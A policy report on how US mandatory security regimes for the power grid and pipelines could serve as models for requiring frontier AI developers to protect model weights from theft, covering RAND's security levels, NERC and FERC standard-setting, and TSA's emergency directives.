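# Mandatory security standards in US infrastructure sectors as models for AI developers

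## What makes a security rule binding, and where AI developers stand

The US government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, among them energy, water, health care, finance and information technology. Private companies and local utilities run most of it, and in most of these sectors they largely decide how well to defend it against hackers. The federal government offers them voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, publishes a Cybersecurity Framework describing what a sound security programme should achieve. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, publishes a shorter list of performance goals, such as changing default passwords and keeping backups.

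Each critical infrastructure sector has a federal agency that passes on threat information and helps with planning, but designating a sector does not give that agency power to regulate anyone. Only a statute can do that. If a president declared AI the seventeenth sector, the declaration alone would not give developers any new security obligations.

Some industries are under a security mandate, meaning a duty that a government can enforce by penalty, by order or by taking away a legal permission. Nuclear plants have such a mandate, as do hospitals and insurers that hold health records. Companies that run the bulk power grid face fines if they break security standards that their own industry drafted. Major pipeline operators have been subject to binding federal orders since 2021, when a ransomware attack shut the Colonial Pipeline. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to extend a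 mandate to water systems in 2023 but gave up within the year, after states sued. These are the nearest American precedents for a rule requiring frontier AI developers (companies that train models at or near the highest current capability) to protect those models from theft.

### The four parts of a working regime

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit research organisation RAND, compares US security regimes in industries from nuclear power to payment cards. It identifies the same four parts in each: a body with the authority and competence to run the regime, a set of requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. The comparison is most useful for cases where one of these parts was weak or missing.

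A regulator needs legal authority to enforce security standards. CISA used to require high-risk chemical plants to meet 18 of them, but it lost the power to enforce any when the underlying statute expired in 2023. A regulator can also have the authority but too few staff. HIPAA, the health-records law, covers more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of staff who investigate violations of it fell by 30 percent, at one point to just 60, while incidents and complaints rose. A regulator of frontier AI developers would have only a handful of companies to watch, so headcount would matter less. Its difficulty would be finding people who can judge whether a company could keep out a foreign intelligence service, since many of them presumably work for intelligence agencies or for the developers themselves.

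Requirements give an auditor something to measure against. They can name the control a company must install or the result it must achieve, and many regimes do both. Requirements also become outdated. By 2020, the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant. Mitch and colleagues point out that a common requirement also makes spending on security less of a competitive disadvantage for a firm, if it trusts that its rivals face the same rule.

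The evidence is clearest on verification. The Department of Health and Human Services at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon let its contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found companies without multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password). It now sends many contractors to outside assessors. Outside checks can also fail. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to issue payment-card security certificates and found that some missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious security flaws could still pass.

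A regulator can enforce a security rule by fining a company that neglects it, withdrawing the company's licence or contract, or publishing the violation. Private bodies can impose some of these penalties too. An industry council sets the payment-card standard, and merchants follow it because the card networks can penalise them, so the standard is binding in practice although it is not a mandate.

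Mitch and colleagues had little public data on how secure the regulated companies actually were, and they drew no firm conclusion about which regime protects best. Their four parts help to explain why companies comply, but they don't show whether a compliant company can keep out a capable attacker, which is what matters for AI models.

### Model weights and who would steal them

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) singled out the weights for protection because they embody all the expensive parts of building a model, including the training, data and algorithmic work. It estimated that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying those development costs. Running it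 takes computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent for roughly 750 words, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights.

The weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. They run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. Even perfect security for weights would not protect this kind of know-how, which is the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). It is held in code, documents and people's memories, and a brief conversation can give some of it away.

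A state that copied a model's weights would get the model without having to build it. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a successful theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The state could also remove the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons, but much of that training is in the weights, where a thief can undo it.

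That may be too high, at least for China. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the best Chinese models only about six months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times the AI computing power. Part of the explanation may be distillation, which copies a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers. The joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other firms of drawing billions of tokens (fragments of text) out of American models to train their own. Distillation never touches the weights, so the advisory is no evidence of weight theft, but it does show that these firms want the capabilities of American models. It also suggests that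 Chinese companies already have an easier way to get part of what the weights would give them, so stealing a current model would gain them months rather than years. A state or criminal group with no AI industry of its own would gain far more.

### Five levels of protection

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the scale that most discussions of model weight security now use. The scale grades a developer's defences by the kind of attacker they are likely to stop, and each level includes every control from the levels below.

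| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of its controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on employees' own devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
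| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

The SL4 control takes advantage of the file's size. If the hardware lets out one megabyte per second, an intruder who has got past every software defence would still need more than eleven days to extract a single terabyte, which gives the security team that long to notice. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought output limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

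The experts disagreed more at each higher level. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed on details of SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed on fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 controls would already stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. A law requiring SL2 would therefore codify what security professionals already accept, but it would do little against foreign intelligence services. A law aimed at those services would have to settle questions on which the experts are still divided.

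There is little material to build such a text from, but the amount is growing. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) noted in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that NIST's general security catalogue lists about 1,000 controls and that frontier AI had no equivalent. RAND's benchmarks filled part of the gap a year later, but RAND said explicitly that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it judged SL5, the top level, impossible to achieve at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write requirements for that level. Its references include the intelligence community's construction rules for rooms that hold secret material and government tests for stray electronic emissions, which suggests how far SL5 goes beyond ordinary corporate security.

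### The case for and against a mandate

Most of the case for a mandate rests on the harm that poor security can do to people outside the company. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. If a plant is sabotaged, its neighbours may lose much more than its owner, so an owner who counts only its own losses will spend too little on security. Similarly, an AI developer whose model weights are stolen loses revenue and some of its lead, but other people suffer whatever harm the thief does with an unrestricted model. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that skimps on security can release its next model sooner than its more careful rivals. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of leading AI companies who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by reluctance to slow down.

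Opponents reply that developers already have every reason to guard their most valuable property, and the money and talent to do it. Several have promised, in published frameworks, to strengthen security as their models grow more capable. The opponents' argument seems right about threats from criminals and commercial rivals, because the company's own potential losses justify most of the spending. It is weaker about threats from states, because SL4 and SL5 require real sacrifices of productivity and convenience, and much of the benefit goes to outsiders. The published frameworks are also not binding and do not use a common standard. A review of those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft found that they drew on half a dozen different reference documents.

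Another objection is that rigid requirements could shut out small companies and slow large ones, while competitors in China face nothing comparable. The worry about small companies looks manageable, because a law can set its threshold high. The model statute that Mitch and colleagues sketch sorts developers into tiers by the computing power they use in training, so the heaviest duties would fall on companies that can afford them.

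The objection that security rules would slow developers down is harder to answer. If China is about six months behind, a rule that delayed American developers by several months would lose much of the lead it was meant to protect. A successful theft could lose the same lead overnight, along with the safeguards. The greater danger depends on how likely a theft is and how much delay the controls would cause, and nobody has published good numbers for either. Mitch and colleagues interviewed few current employees of AI companies, so their picture of the burden on industry is partly guesswork. They do not recommend a single option. They think strict federal standards make sense for policymakers who believe frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter arrangements for those who doubt it.

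### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no general federal rule requires a frontier AI developer to secure its weights to a set standard. The executive order that President Trump signed in June set up a voluntary partnership, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained, and the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. Some states have imposed their own duties. The relevant measures in Congress were still proposals on 18 November, when the law firm Crowell & Moring surveyed them in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A binding rule could still come about in several ways. Congress could copy the grid, where industry drafts the standards and a federal agency enforces them, or it could let an agency issue emergency orders like those issued to pipelines. An agency could try to read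 a security duty into a law it already administers, as the EPA did with water. The Commerce Department could use export controls, and the president could use emergency economic powers. Federal agencies could attach security conditions to their contracts, and regulators could perhaps do the same with the grid connections that data centres need. States could go further than they have, unless Congress overrides them. A major theft might also lead to emergency rules, though that would depend on what powers agencies already had.

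## The power grid: standards written by industry and enforced by government

In 2005, Congress passed a law that created the grid's system of enforceable standards. The utilities' reliability rules had been voluntary for almost forty years before that.

### How the rules became law

In November 1965, a power failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. Government investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the utilities founded a body to write them, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC could not punish companies that ignored its rules. Mitch and colleagues report that some companies did not fully follow the rules, and that NERC itself pressed Congress for the power to enforce them.

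Congress considered mandatory grid standards before the blackout that led it to adopt them. A bill that failed in the 2001–2002 Congress would have let NERC file its existing standards with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, so that FERC could make them mandatory. In August 2003, the largest blackout in the grid's history hit about 50 million people. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had broken NERC's voluntary rules, and their top recommendation was to make standards enforceable. Two years later, Congress provided for enforceable standards in the Energy Policy Act.

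The act added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section, FERC certifies a single private body to write and enforce reliability standards for the bulk power system, and it certified NERC in 2006. The bulk power system includes the high-voltage network and the generation that keeps it stable, but not local distribution. Once FERC approves a standard, every user, owner and operator of the system must comply. Congress included cybersecurity in the definition of a reliability standard from the start.

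The first cyber rules took longer. FERC approved eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in January 2008, in *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), usually called Order 706. Binder (2008) counted 160 requirements in them, on matters from staff training to physical access, in *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP)*, a set of slides from FERC's reliability office. According to ERCOT (2008), which runs most of the Texas grid, the order came 72 weeks after NERC filed the standards and 104 weeks after NERC posted the last draft before the industry vote. FERC's *Cyber and Grid Security* states that FERC also told NERC to make significant changes to the standards it had just approved.

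### Why FERC can order a standard but not write one

FERC can approve a standard that NERC files if it finds the text just, reasonable and in the public interest. If FERC disapproves, it must send the standard back to NERC (a "remand") and cannot redraft it. Where no standard exists, FERC can order NERC to submit one that deals with "a specific matter", but NERC still chooses the wording.

Congress presumably wanted people who run power systems to draft the standards. It told FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but FERC may not defer to NERC on whether a standard would favour some companies over others. A private drafter is also practical because the American and Canadian grids are physically connected. A US agency could not write rules for Ontario, but a private body can seek recognition in both countries, as Section 215 requires the certified body to do.

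The drawback of this division of labour is that NERC can propose something narrower than FERC asked for, and FERC's only remedy is to ask again. Under a separate provision, *Critical electric infrastructure security*, Congress lets the energy secretary issue temporary orders directly once the president declares a grid security emergency, but permanent requirements still go through NERC.

### Nearly seven years for one rule

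FERC's effort to get utilities to monitor the inside of their networks shows how long this process takes. The older CIP standards concentrated on the electronic perimeter around a protected network. An intruder who got past it, or a vendor with legitimate access, could move from machine to machine with little risk of being noticed. Internal monitoring means recording the traffic between those machines, learning what normal traffic looks like and flagging departures from it. An AI developer would want the same monitoring on the networks that hold its model weights.

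In January 2022, FERC proposed that the rule cover every control system in the "high" and "medium" impact categories. Utilities assign these categories themselves, using criteria in a standard called CIP-002, based on how much harm the grid would suffer if someone disabled or misused the system. The category determines which controls the other CIP standards require. Commenters persuaded FERC to exclude medium-impact systems that nobody can reach over an outside network connection. FERC asked NERC to study those systems and the low-impact ones instead.

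FERC issued *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System* (2023), or Order 887, on 19 January. The order set the objectives and left NERC to decide how to achieve them. Companies would have to establish a baseline of normal traffic, detect unauthorised activity, and keep logs that an attacker could not easily erase. NERC had 15 months from the order's effective date in April to write the standards.

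A NERC team of industry specialists then drafts the standard, posts it for comment and revises it, often several times. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024), which set out when companies would have to comply, changed between December 2023 and February 2024. The draft then goes to a ballot. Under NERC's rules at the time, voters belonged to ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large and small customers, and government bodies. A standard passed if at least three-quarters of the registered voters took part and two-thirds of the vote, weighted by segment, was in favour. NERC's board then had to adopt it. If the voters refuse to pass a standard that FERC has ordered, NERC's rules allow the board to step in, which limits the industry's veto.

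NERC filed the resulting standard, CIP-015-1, on 24 June 2024, about two weeks before its deadline. FERC proposed to approve the standard that September and received five sets of comments, none of which opposed approval. FERC published its decision on 2 July 2025 as Order 907, *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025).

By then FERC had found that the standard did not require monitoring of the systems that control electronic and physical access. An attacker who took over one of these systems could enter the protected network looking like a trusted user. NERC had confined the monitoring to the inside of the perimeter, arguing that the industry should spend its limited resources on the most critical networks. FERC could have remanded the whole standard, but it approved the narrow version and ordered NERC to extend it within 12 months of 2 September 2025.

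The utilities' trade associations had opposed the extension, citing budgets, supply chains and a shortage of staff. They also warned that more monitoring would overwhelm analysts with false alarms. They asked FERC to wait until companies had implemented the first version and then commission a feasibility study. NERC sided with FERC.

Brooks writes in *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved*, a post for the security company Dragos, that the first version becomes enforceable on 1 October 2028. Many companies will have two more years, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*. So the first companies will have to monitor their internal networks six years and nine months after FERC proposed the idea, and others nearly nine years after. Nobody seems to have behaved unreasonably, since NERC met its deadline and FERC took about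 a year to review a technical rule.

### A faster case after the Metcalf attack

The same procedure has moved much faster. In April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. FERC issued no binding requirement in response for almost 11 months. In March 2014, as newspapers and senators asked questions, it ordered NERC to produce a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC shortened its usual comment and ballot periods and filed CIP-014 in 11 weeks.

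| Step | CIP-014, physical security | CIP-015, internal monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| FERC orders a standard | March 2014 | January 2023 |
| NERC files it | May 2014 | June 2024 |
| FERC approves it | November 2014 | Mid-2025 |
| Companies must start to comply | October 2015 | October 2028 |

The physical security standard took 19 months to go from order to enforcement, and the monitoring standard will take 68. The physical security standard's shorter deadline explains part of the difference. I think what each standard requires matters more, but the evidence in this report cannot separate the two effects.

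CIP-014 applies only to substations whose loss could set off cascading failures, and to the control centres that run them. Owners had to identify these sites, have an outside party check the list, assess the threats and write a protection plan. This work is mostly analysis by a limited number of companies, whereas internal monitoring requires buying equipment and tuning it at many sites. A first standard for AI developers could resemble CIP-014, because there are few developers and each could start by writing a plan for outsiders to review. Hardware that limits the flow of data out of the systems storing model weights would take longer to put in place, regardless of who required it.

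### Audits, fines and gaps

Regional bodies carry out most audits on NERC's behalf and visit the main grid operators at least every three years. If NERC finds a violation, it must give the company notice and a chance to be heard. It then files the penalty and the record with FERC. The penalty takes effect no earlier than the 31st day after filing, and FERC can change it or set it aside. FERC can also penalise a company on its own initiative. Any penalty must reflect how serious the violation was and what the company did to fix it.

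Idaho National Laboratory's *Navigating U.S. Standards and Regulation for Digital Energy Systems* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as a round $1 million per violation per day, but inflation adjustments have raised the legal maximum above $1.5 million. Actual fines are far lower. In January 2019, NERC announced a $10 million settlement with a company it did not name, at the time its largest penalty under the CIP standards. The settlement covered 127 violations, an average of less than $80,000 each.

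A fine of that size would hardly trouble a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. Mitch and colleagues sketch a government-run regime for AI in which fines for critical violations start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, perhaps capped at 2 percent of annual revenue. The regulator could also halt training or deployment until the developer fixed the problem, which would probably worry the developer more than the fines.

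The standards also exclude much of the grid. They generally apply to transmission at 100 kilovolts or more and to power plants above a certain size. A 2014 estimate cited by Idaho National Laboratory puts this at only 10 to 20 percent of the grid's physical assets by number, though it includes the most important ones. Communications equipment outside the perimeter is exempt even when it carries the data that operators use to control the grid. In 2023, the state-linked hacking group Volt Typhoon entered the network of a municipal utility that was too small for the CIP standards to apply. The group got in through an unpatched firewall and stayed for more than 300 days, until the FBI told the utility.

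This doesn't show that the standards would have kept the hackers out, because most of the grid's assets fall below the thresholds and one would expect many incidents there anyway. The standards also don't match the best available guidance where they do apply. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that they did not fully address NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Mitch and colleagues take this as a sign that rules written by industry may be less stringent. This is only one comparison, and a rule can depart from NIST's list without being weaker in practice. But together with NERC's narrow first draft of CIP-015, it suggests that an industry drafter tends to do somewhat less than a regulator would like.

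### What Congress would have to write for AI

NERC could not set security standards for AI developers under its current authority, which covers only the bulk power system. Its interest in AI data centres is in the electricity they draw. Congress would need to pass a new statute, and section 215 is a reasonable template for its procedure. It provides for one certified body, independent of the companies it regulates, and an agency that can approve the body's standards, remand them or order new ones.

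A law on model weights would be harder to define than the grid standards, because the bulk power system is a physical network and engineers can say roughly where it ends. The law would have to specify which companies it covers and which models, perhaps by the computing power used to train them. If it covered only developers, it would leave out the cloud providers that store and run many of the models, much as the CIP standards leave out the communications lines between protected sites.

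Congress would also have to define the purpose of the standards. Section 215 defines reliable operation as preventing instability, uncontrolled separation and cascading failures, including those a cyberattack could cause. An equivalent definition for AI would specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop. If Congress did not specify them, the body drafting the standards would in effect choose between SL3 and SL5, and its members would have a strong incentive to choose SL3 because it is cheaper.

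Congress requires NERC to work openly and invite public comment, and anyone can read the CIP standards. But a body writing rules to protect AI developers from foreign intelligence services would want to know how those services operate, which is often classified. The statute would need to allow cleared staff to draft some requirements in private without helping developers use secrecy to hide weak ones.

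Finding an agency to supervise the standards is a bigger problem. FERC and its predecessor had regulated electricity companies for decades before 2005, so it had lawyers, engineers and a working relationship with the industry. No agency is in that position with AI developers. Without expert staff, an agency would have little basis for rejecting a standard, so its approval would be little assurance that the standard was adequate. Mitch and colleagues suggest building up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates models by voluntary agreement.

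### Who would vote

NERC's ballots work reasonably well because hundreds of organisations with different interests take part, and no single company can decide the result. If six frontier AI developers each had one vote and a standard needed two-thirds to pass, any three of them could block it.

AI developers would also be voting on each other's costs. Most utilities have their own territory and do not compete with their neighbours for customers, but AI developers compete directly. A company with strong security might support an expensive rule because it would hurt a rival, and the rival might vote against a sensible rule for competitive reasons too. FERC can usually treat competition as a minor issue when it reviews a security standard. An AI regulator would have to consider it nearly every time, and would get most of its technical advice on how a standard affects competition from the developers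 themselves.

Adding other voting segments, such as cloud providers, chipmakers, security firms and large customers, would dilute AI developers' votes less than it seems, because some cloud providers have a stake in AI development. Google is both a developer and a cloud provider, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers whose models they host. The independent votes would have to come from security specialists, public bodies and perhaps customers. A statute could reserve a majority for them, but industry would then be advising on the standards more than writing them.

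A simpler safeguard would be for the agency to order a standard on a specific matter, as FERC does, and to write the standard itself if the industry body failed to deliver an adequate one by a deadline. FERC cannot write standards itself. An AI regulator with this power would still draw on developers' expertise, but developers would have much less to gain from delay.

### Whether one developer's theft harms the others

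Utilities accepted binding rules partly to protect themselves from each other, a reason AI developers may not share. When one utility neglects its equipment, the failure can spread across the network and black out its neighbours. Mitch and colleagues call this the problem of weak links. They see the same problem in payment cards, where widespread fraud pushed the industry to write common standards.

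If someone steals one developer's weights, the other developers' models keep running. But those developers may face a new competitor, and the public may trust the whole industry less. A thief might also use the stolen model to help attack other companies. Developers share some suppliers, so a breach at a cloud provider or contractor could expose several of them at once. These connections are looser than the physical ones between power plants, and a developer might even gain from a rival's embarrassment.

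Theft of model weights looks more like sabotage at a chemical plant than like a blackout, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. In the cases that Mitch and colleagues studied, the government led the regimes meant to prevent catastrophes of that kind. They looked at only a few industries, so the pattern may not hold in every industry, but it is a reason to doubt that AI developers would write strict rules for themselves just because utilities did.

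### Two proposals for AI

Christopher Covino made the most direct case for copying the grid in a 2024 essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He proposed that Congress let an industry body write and enforce standards for AI developers under the supervision of a federal agency, as NERC does under FERC. His reasons were largely political. He thought Republicans and industry lobbyists would block a conventional regulator, but he noted that Republicans had sponsored a bill to create a NERC-style body for water utilities, with industry support. He thought AI developers might also come to prefer self-regulation to a conventional regulator. They already had a possible starting point in the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association that several of them had founded.

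Covino expected developers to prefer having no rules, and he accepted that worries about self-policing, regulatory capture and lax standards were valid. To address them, he proposed strong oversight, a technically competent agency and a role for civil society. These answer the worry about capture, at least on paper. He did not explain how a handful of direct competitors would vote, or why they would want to bind each other when they don't share a grid. He also acknowledged that the utilities' system had evolved over decades, while the Frontier Model Forum has existed only since 2023.

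Mitch and colleagues describe the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization, an industry-led alternative that needs no statute. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to obey its rules. One committee, including developers and outside security experts, would write the standards. Government liaisons would attend without a vote. A developer would register its model, assess itself and then submit to an independent audit. A second committee would decide on certification and list the result in a public registry. A neutral panel would hear appeals. Members that failed to fix problems could lose their certificates, and the organisation could publish their failures.

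The design handles auditing better than incentives. A separate committee would accredit the outside auditors. But a developer that disliked the rules could stay out or leave, so the organisation would have an incentive to keep them mild. Mitch and colleagues rate both the design's security and likely compliance with it as medium-low. They note that even the industry-led regimes they studied ended up relying on government powers for enforcement, and that no equivalent powers exist for AI.

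This organisation would be much like NERC before 2005, but with better auditing. It could still be worth having. NERC developed written standards and experienced staff during its voluntary years, before Congress made compliance compulsory, and an AI body could do the same groundwork. A later statute could then add federal approval and fines. The statute would also have to change who votes on standards, because voting rules that suited a voluntary club of developers would give them too much control over a mandatory standard.

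## Pipelines: emergency directives after the Colonial Pipeline attack

Since 2021, major pipeline operators have had to follow orders from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). TSA, best known for airport screening, is responsible for security in every mode of transport, including pipelines. In 2001, Congress gave it the power to issue emergency orders, which it first used for pipeline cybersecurity in 2021.

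### Voluntary guidelines before 2021

In 2007, Congress authorised the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to regulate pipeline security, according to *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*, a briefing by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. TSA preferred to work with the industry through voluntary guidelines, despite several calls for mandatory standards. Before the Colonial Pipeline attack, it had issued only nonbinding guidance, including Pipeline Security Guidelines in 2018, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Updates Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2023).

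TSA had some idea of what companies were doing from visits to pipeline headquarters, which its staff have made since 2003 with the operator's consent. On each visit, they work through 150 questions about security planning. They make about 21 visits a year, so visiting each of the 100 largest operators once would take nearly five years. But the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that TSA did not track which companies had adopted its guidelines. Critics complained that TSA could not enforce the guidelines and that companies applied them unevenly.

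### The attack

Colonial Pipeline operates 5,500 miles of pipeline that bring fuel to the Eastern Seaboard. In spring 2021, criminals using DarkSide ransomware got into its business network through an old remote-access account. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, told a Senate committee in June that only a password protected the account. Multifactor authentication, an SL1 control, would probably have stopped that login.

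On 7 May an employee found a ransom note on a company computer, and Colonial shut down the whole pipeline within about an hour. The intruders had not taken over any pumps, but Colonial did not know how far they had got and feared that the ransomware would spread from the business network to the systems that control the pipeline.

Colonial began restarting the line on 12 May, and deliveries took several more days to return to normal. Meanwhile panic buying emptied filling stations across the south-east. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin, and in June the Justice Department recovered bitcoin then worth about $2.3 million.

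### Orders without advance comment

US agencies normally make binding rules through notice and comment. They publish a draft, consider public comments, publish a final rule and then usually wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. A provision of the 2001 law, 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2), lets TSA skip these steps if its head, the Administrator, decides that a security directive "must be issued immediately in order to protect transportation security". The Administrator does not need the homeland security secretary's approval, and executive orders that require a cost-benefit analysis do not apply.

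Pipeline operators can comment on TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D* (2024) after it is issued. TSA may amend the directive in response, but comments do not delay it. An operator that cannot carry out a measure must tell TSA immediately and can propose an alternative for TSA to approve.

A directive lapses after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. According to the Department of Homeland Security's notice *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025), the Board consists of the secretaries of homeland security, transportation, defence and the treasury, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence (or people they designate), and a representative of the National Security Council. The Board has usually ratified pipeline directives within about a month.

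The Board can stop TSA from acting alone, but its members all serve in the executive branch and are unlikely to stop a directive that the White House wants. Ratification removes the 90-day limit, and Hunton Andrews Kurth noted that the first directive would then remain in effect indefinitely. The one-year terms of pipeline directives are TSA's own practice.

### Two series of directives

TSA issued its first pipeline directive on 27 May 2021, 20 days after the attack, and it took effect the next day. Operators that TSA had designated as critical had to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, at first within 12 hours and since 2022 within 24. They also had to name a cybersecurity coordinator whom the government could reach at any hour. Finally, they had to compare their practices with the 2018 guidelines, identify the gaps and tell the government how and when they would close them.

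The gap assessment relied on guidelines that TSA had already written. The guidelines remained voluntary, but a company now had to state in writing where it fell short of them. Without them, TSA would have had to write a standard in those 20 days or issue a directive that required little beyond reporting.

TSA issued a second directive on 19 July 2021, which required specific defensive measures. Operators objected strongly, and a year later TSA rewrote the directive to set outcomes instead (TSA, 2022). Covered operators must now write a plan for protecting their systems and get TSA's approval for it. They must also maintain an incident response plan, test it every year, and send TSA an annual plan for assessing whether their defences work.

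| Directive | Issued | Ratified | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-01 | 27 May 2021 | 3 July 2021 | Incident reports, coordinator, gap assessment |
| 2021-02 | 19 July 2021 | 17 August 2021 | Specific defensive measures |
| 2021-02C | 21 July 2022 | 19 August 2022 | Outcomes, with plans that TSA approves |
| 2021-01D | 29 May 2024 | 28 June 2024 | Renewal with minor revisions |
| 2021-02E | 26 July 2024 | 23 August 2024 | Renewal, clarifying duties shared with third parties |

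TSA has renewed both series every year, adding a letter to the number each time. In August 2025 the latest versions on TSA's public list were 01E and 02F, both dated 3 May 2025. If TSA has kept to one-year terms, their successors are in force in late 2026, though this is unconfirmed. TSA planned to continue. In January 2026 it asked the White House budget office, which must approve federal paperwork, for three more years of permission to collect the documents the second series requires.

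### Paperwork and inspections

TSA's latest estimate is that its information collection will take 100 respondents a total of 80,231 hours a year, according to the Federal Register notice *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026). All but 231 of those hours come from the second series of directives, and the rest come from the voluntary visits. The country has more than 2,200 pipeline operators, but the top 100 carry 85 percent of the hazardous liquids and natural gas, according to TSA's statement supporting the request to OMB (2026).

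The total comes to 800 hours a year for each operator. Half of that is for the main security plan, assuming a manager and four analysts spend two weeks updating it. The annual assessment plan and the compliance records take 160 hours each, and the incident response plan takes 80. TSA estimates the cost at $7.57 million a year for the industry, or about $75,000 per operator.

These figures cover only the paperwork, not new equipment or the staff who run it, so they are a poor measure of the directives' total cost. They also reflect the process after it had become routine. Three companies in a TSA study said that their first plans, between 2021 and 2023, had often needed several rounds of revision, and that they had been confused about what TSA wanted and how much detail it expected. By January 2026, TSA had approved the main security plans and assessment plans of every operator subject to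 the directives.

TSA's own workload is small. It expects to inspect 100 operators a year, with two inspectors spending 24 hours each on every inspection. It allows another 32 hours to review changes to each security plan and four to review each assessment plan. The total is 8,400 hours a year, roughly the work of four full-time employees. The cost to TSA, including travel, is about $1.2 million.

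Each designated operator can expect an inspection about once a year, whereas NERC's regional bodies audit the main grid operators at least every three years. But TSA's inspectors check whether a company is following its own approved plan, so if TSA approves a weak plan, the company can pass inspection with weak security. The review of the plan may therefore be the most important judgement in the system, and TSA allots a manager and an analyst a total of four working days for it.

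### The unfinished permanent rule

Scott Gorton, who ran TSA's surface transport policy, described the directives in Industrial Cyber's *TSA directives enhance oil and gas pipeline cybersecurity* as "intended to be temporary measures". TSA took a first step towards a permanent rule in 2022, when it asked for public views on what the rule should contain. It published a full proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, on 7 November 2024, three and a half years after the attack.

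The rule would cover about 293 companies and public bodies: 115 pipeline facilities and systems, 73 freight railroads, 34 passenger railroads and transit agencies, and 71 bus operators. The bus operators would mainly have to report incidents. Higher-risk pipelines and railroads would need a full three-part programme. Every year, they would compare their security with a target based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. They would write an implementation plan that named the people responsible and described the planned measures. They would also schedule regular assessments, and any outside assessors would have to be independent.

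Most of these requirements resemble what pipelines already do under the directives. If they were permanent, TSA would not have to justify an emergency every year, and companies could invest knowing that the requirements would not expire. The estimated cost is $2.14 billion over ten years, or roughly $730,000 a year for the average organisation covered. A bus company that only files reports would pay far less than a large pipeline operator.

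The comment period closed in February 2025, but the Congressional Research Service (CRS) reported that TSA had still not issued a final rule in June 2026. CRS thought the Trump administration's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay the rule and affect its scope. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) names three rules that TSA planned to issue in the fiscal year ending in September 2026. This rule, which would permanently replace the emergency orders, is not among them, though the administration has kept those orders in effect.

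### What TSA gained and lost by moving fast

TSA could act within 20 days because it already had the legal power, a list of critical operators and a set of written guidelines, and the Colonial Pipeline attack created the political will to use them. Congress had passed the law granting that power two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, presumably with hijackings in mind, but the term "transportation security" was broad enough to cover ransomware on a fuel company's computers.

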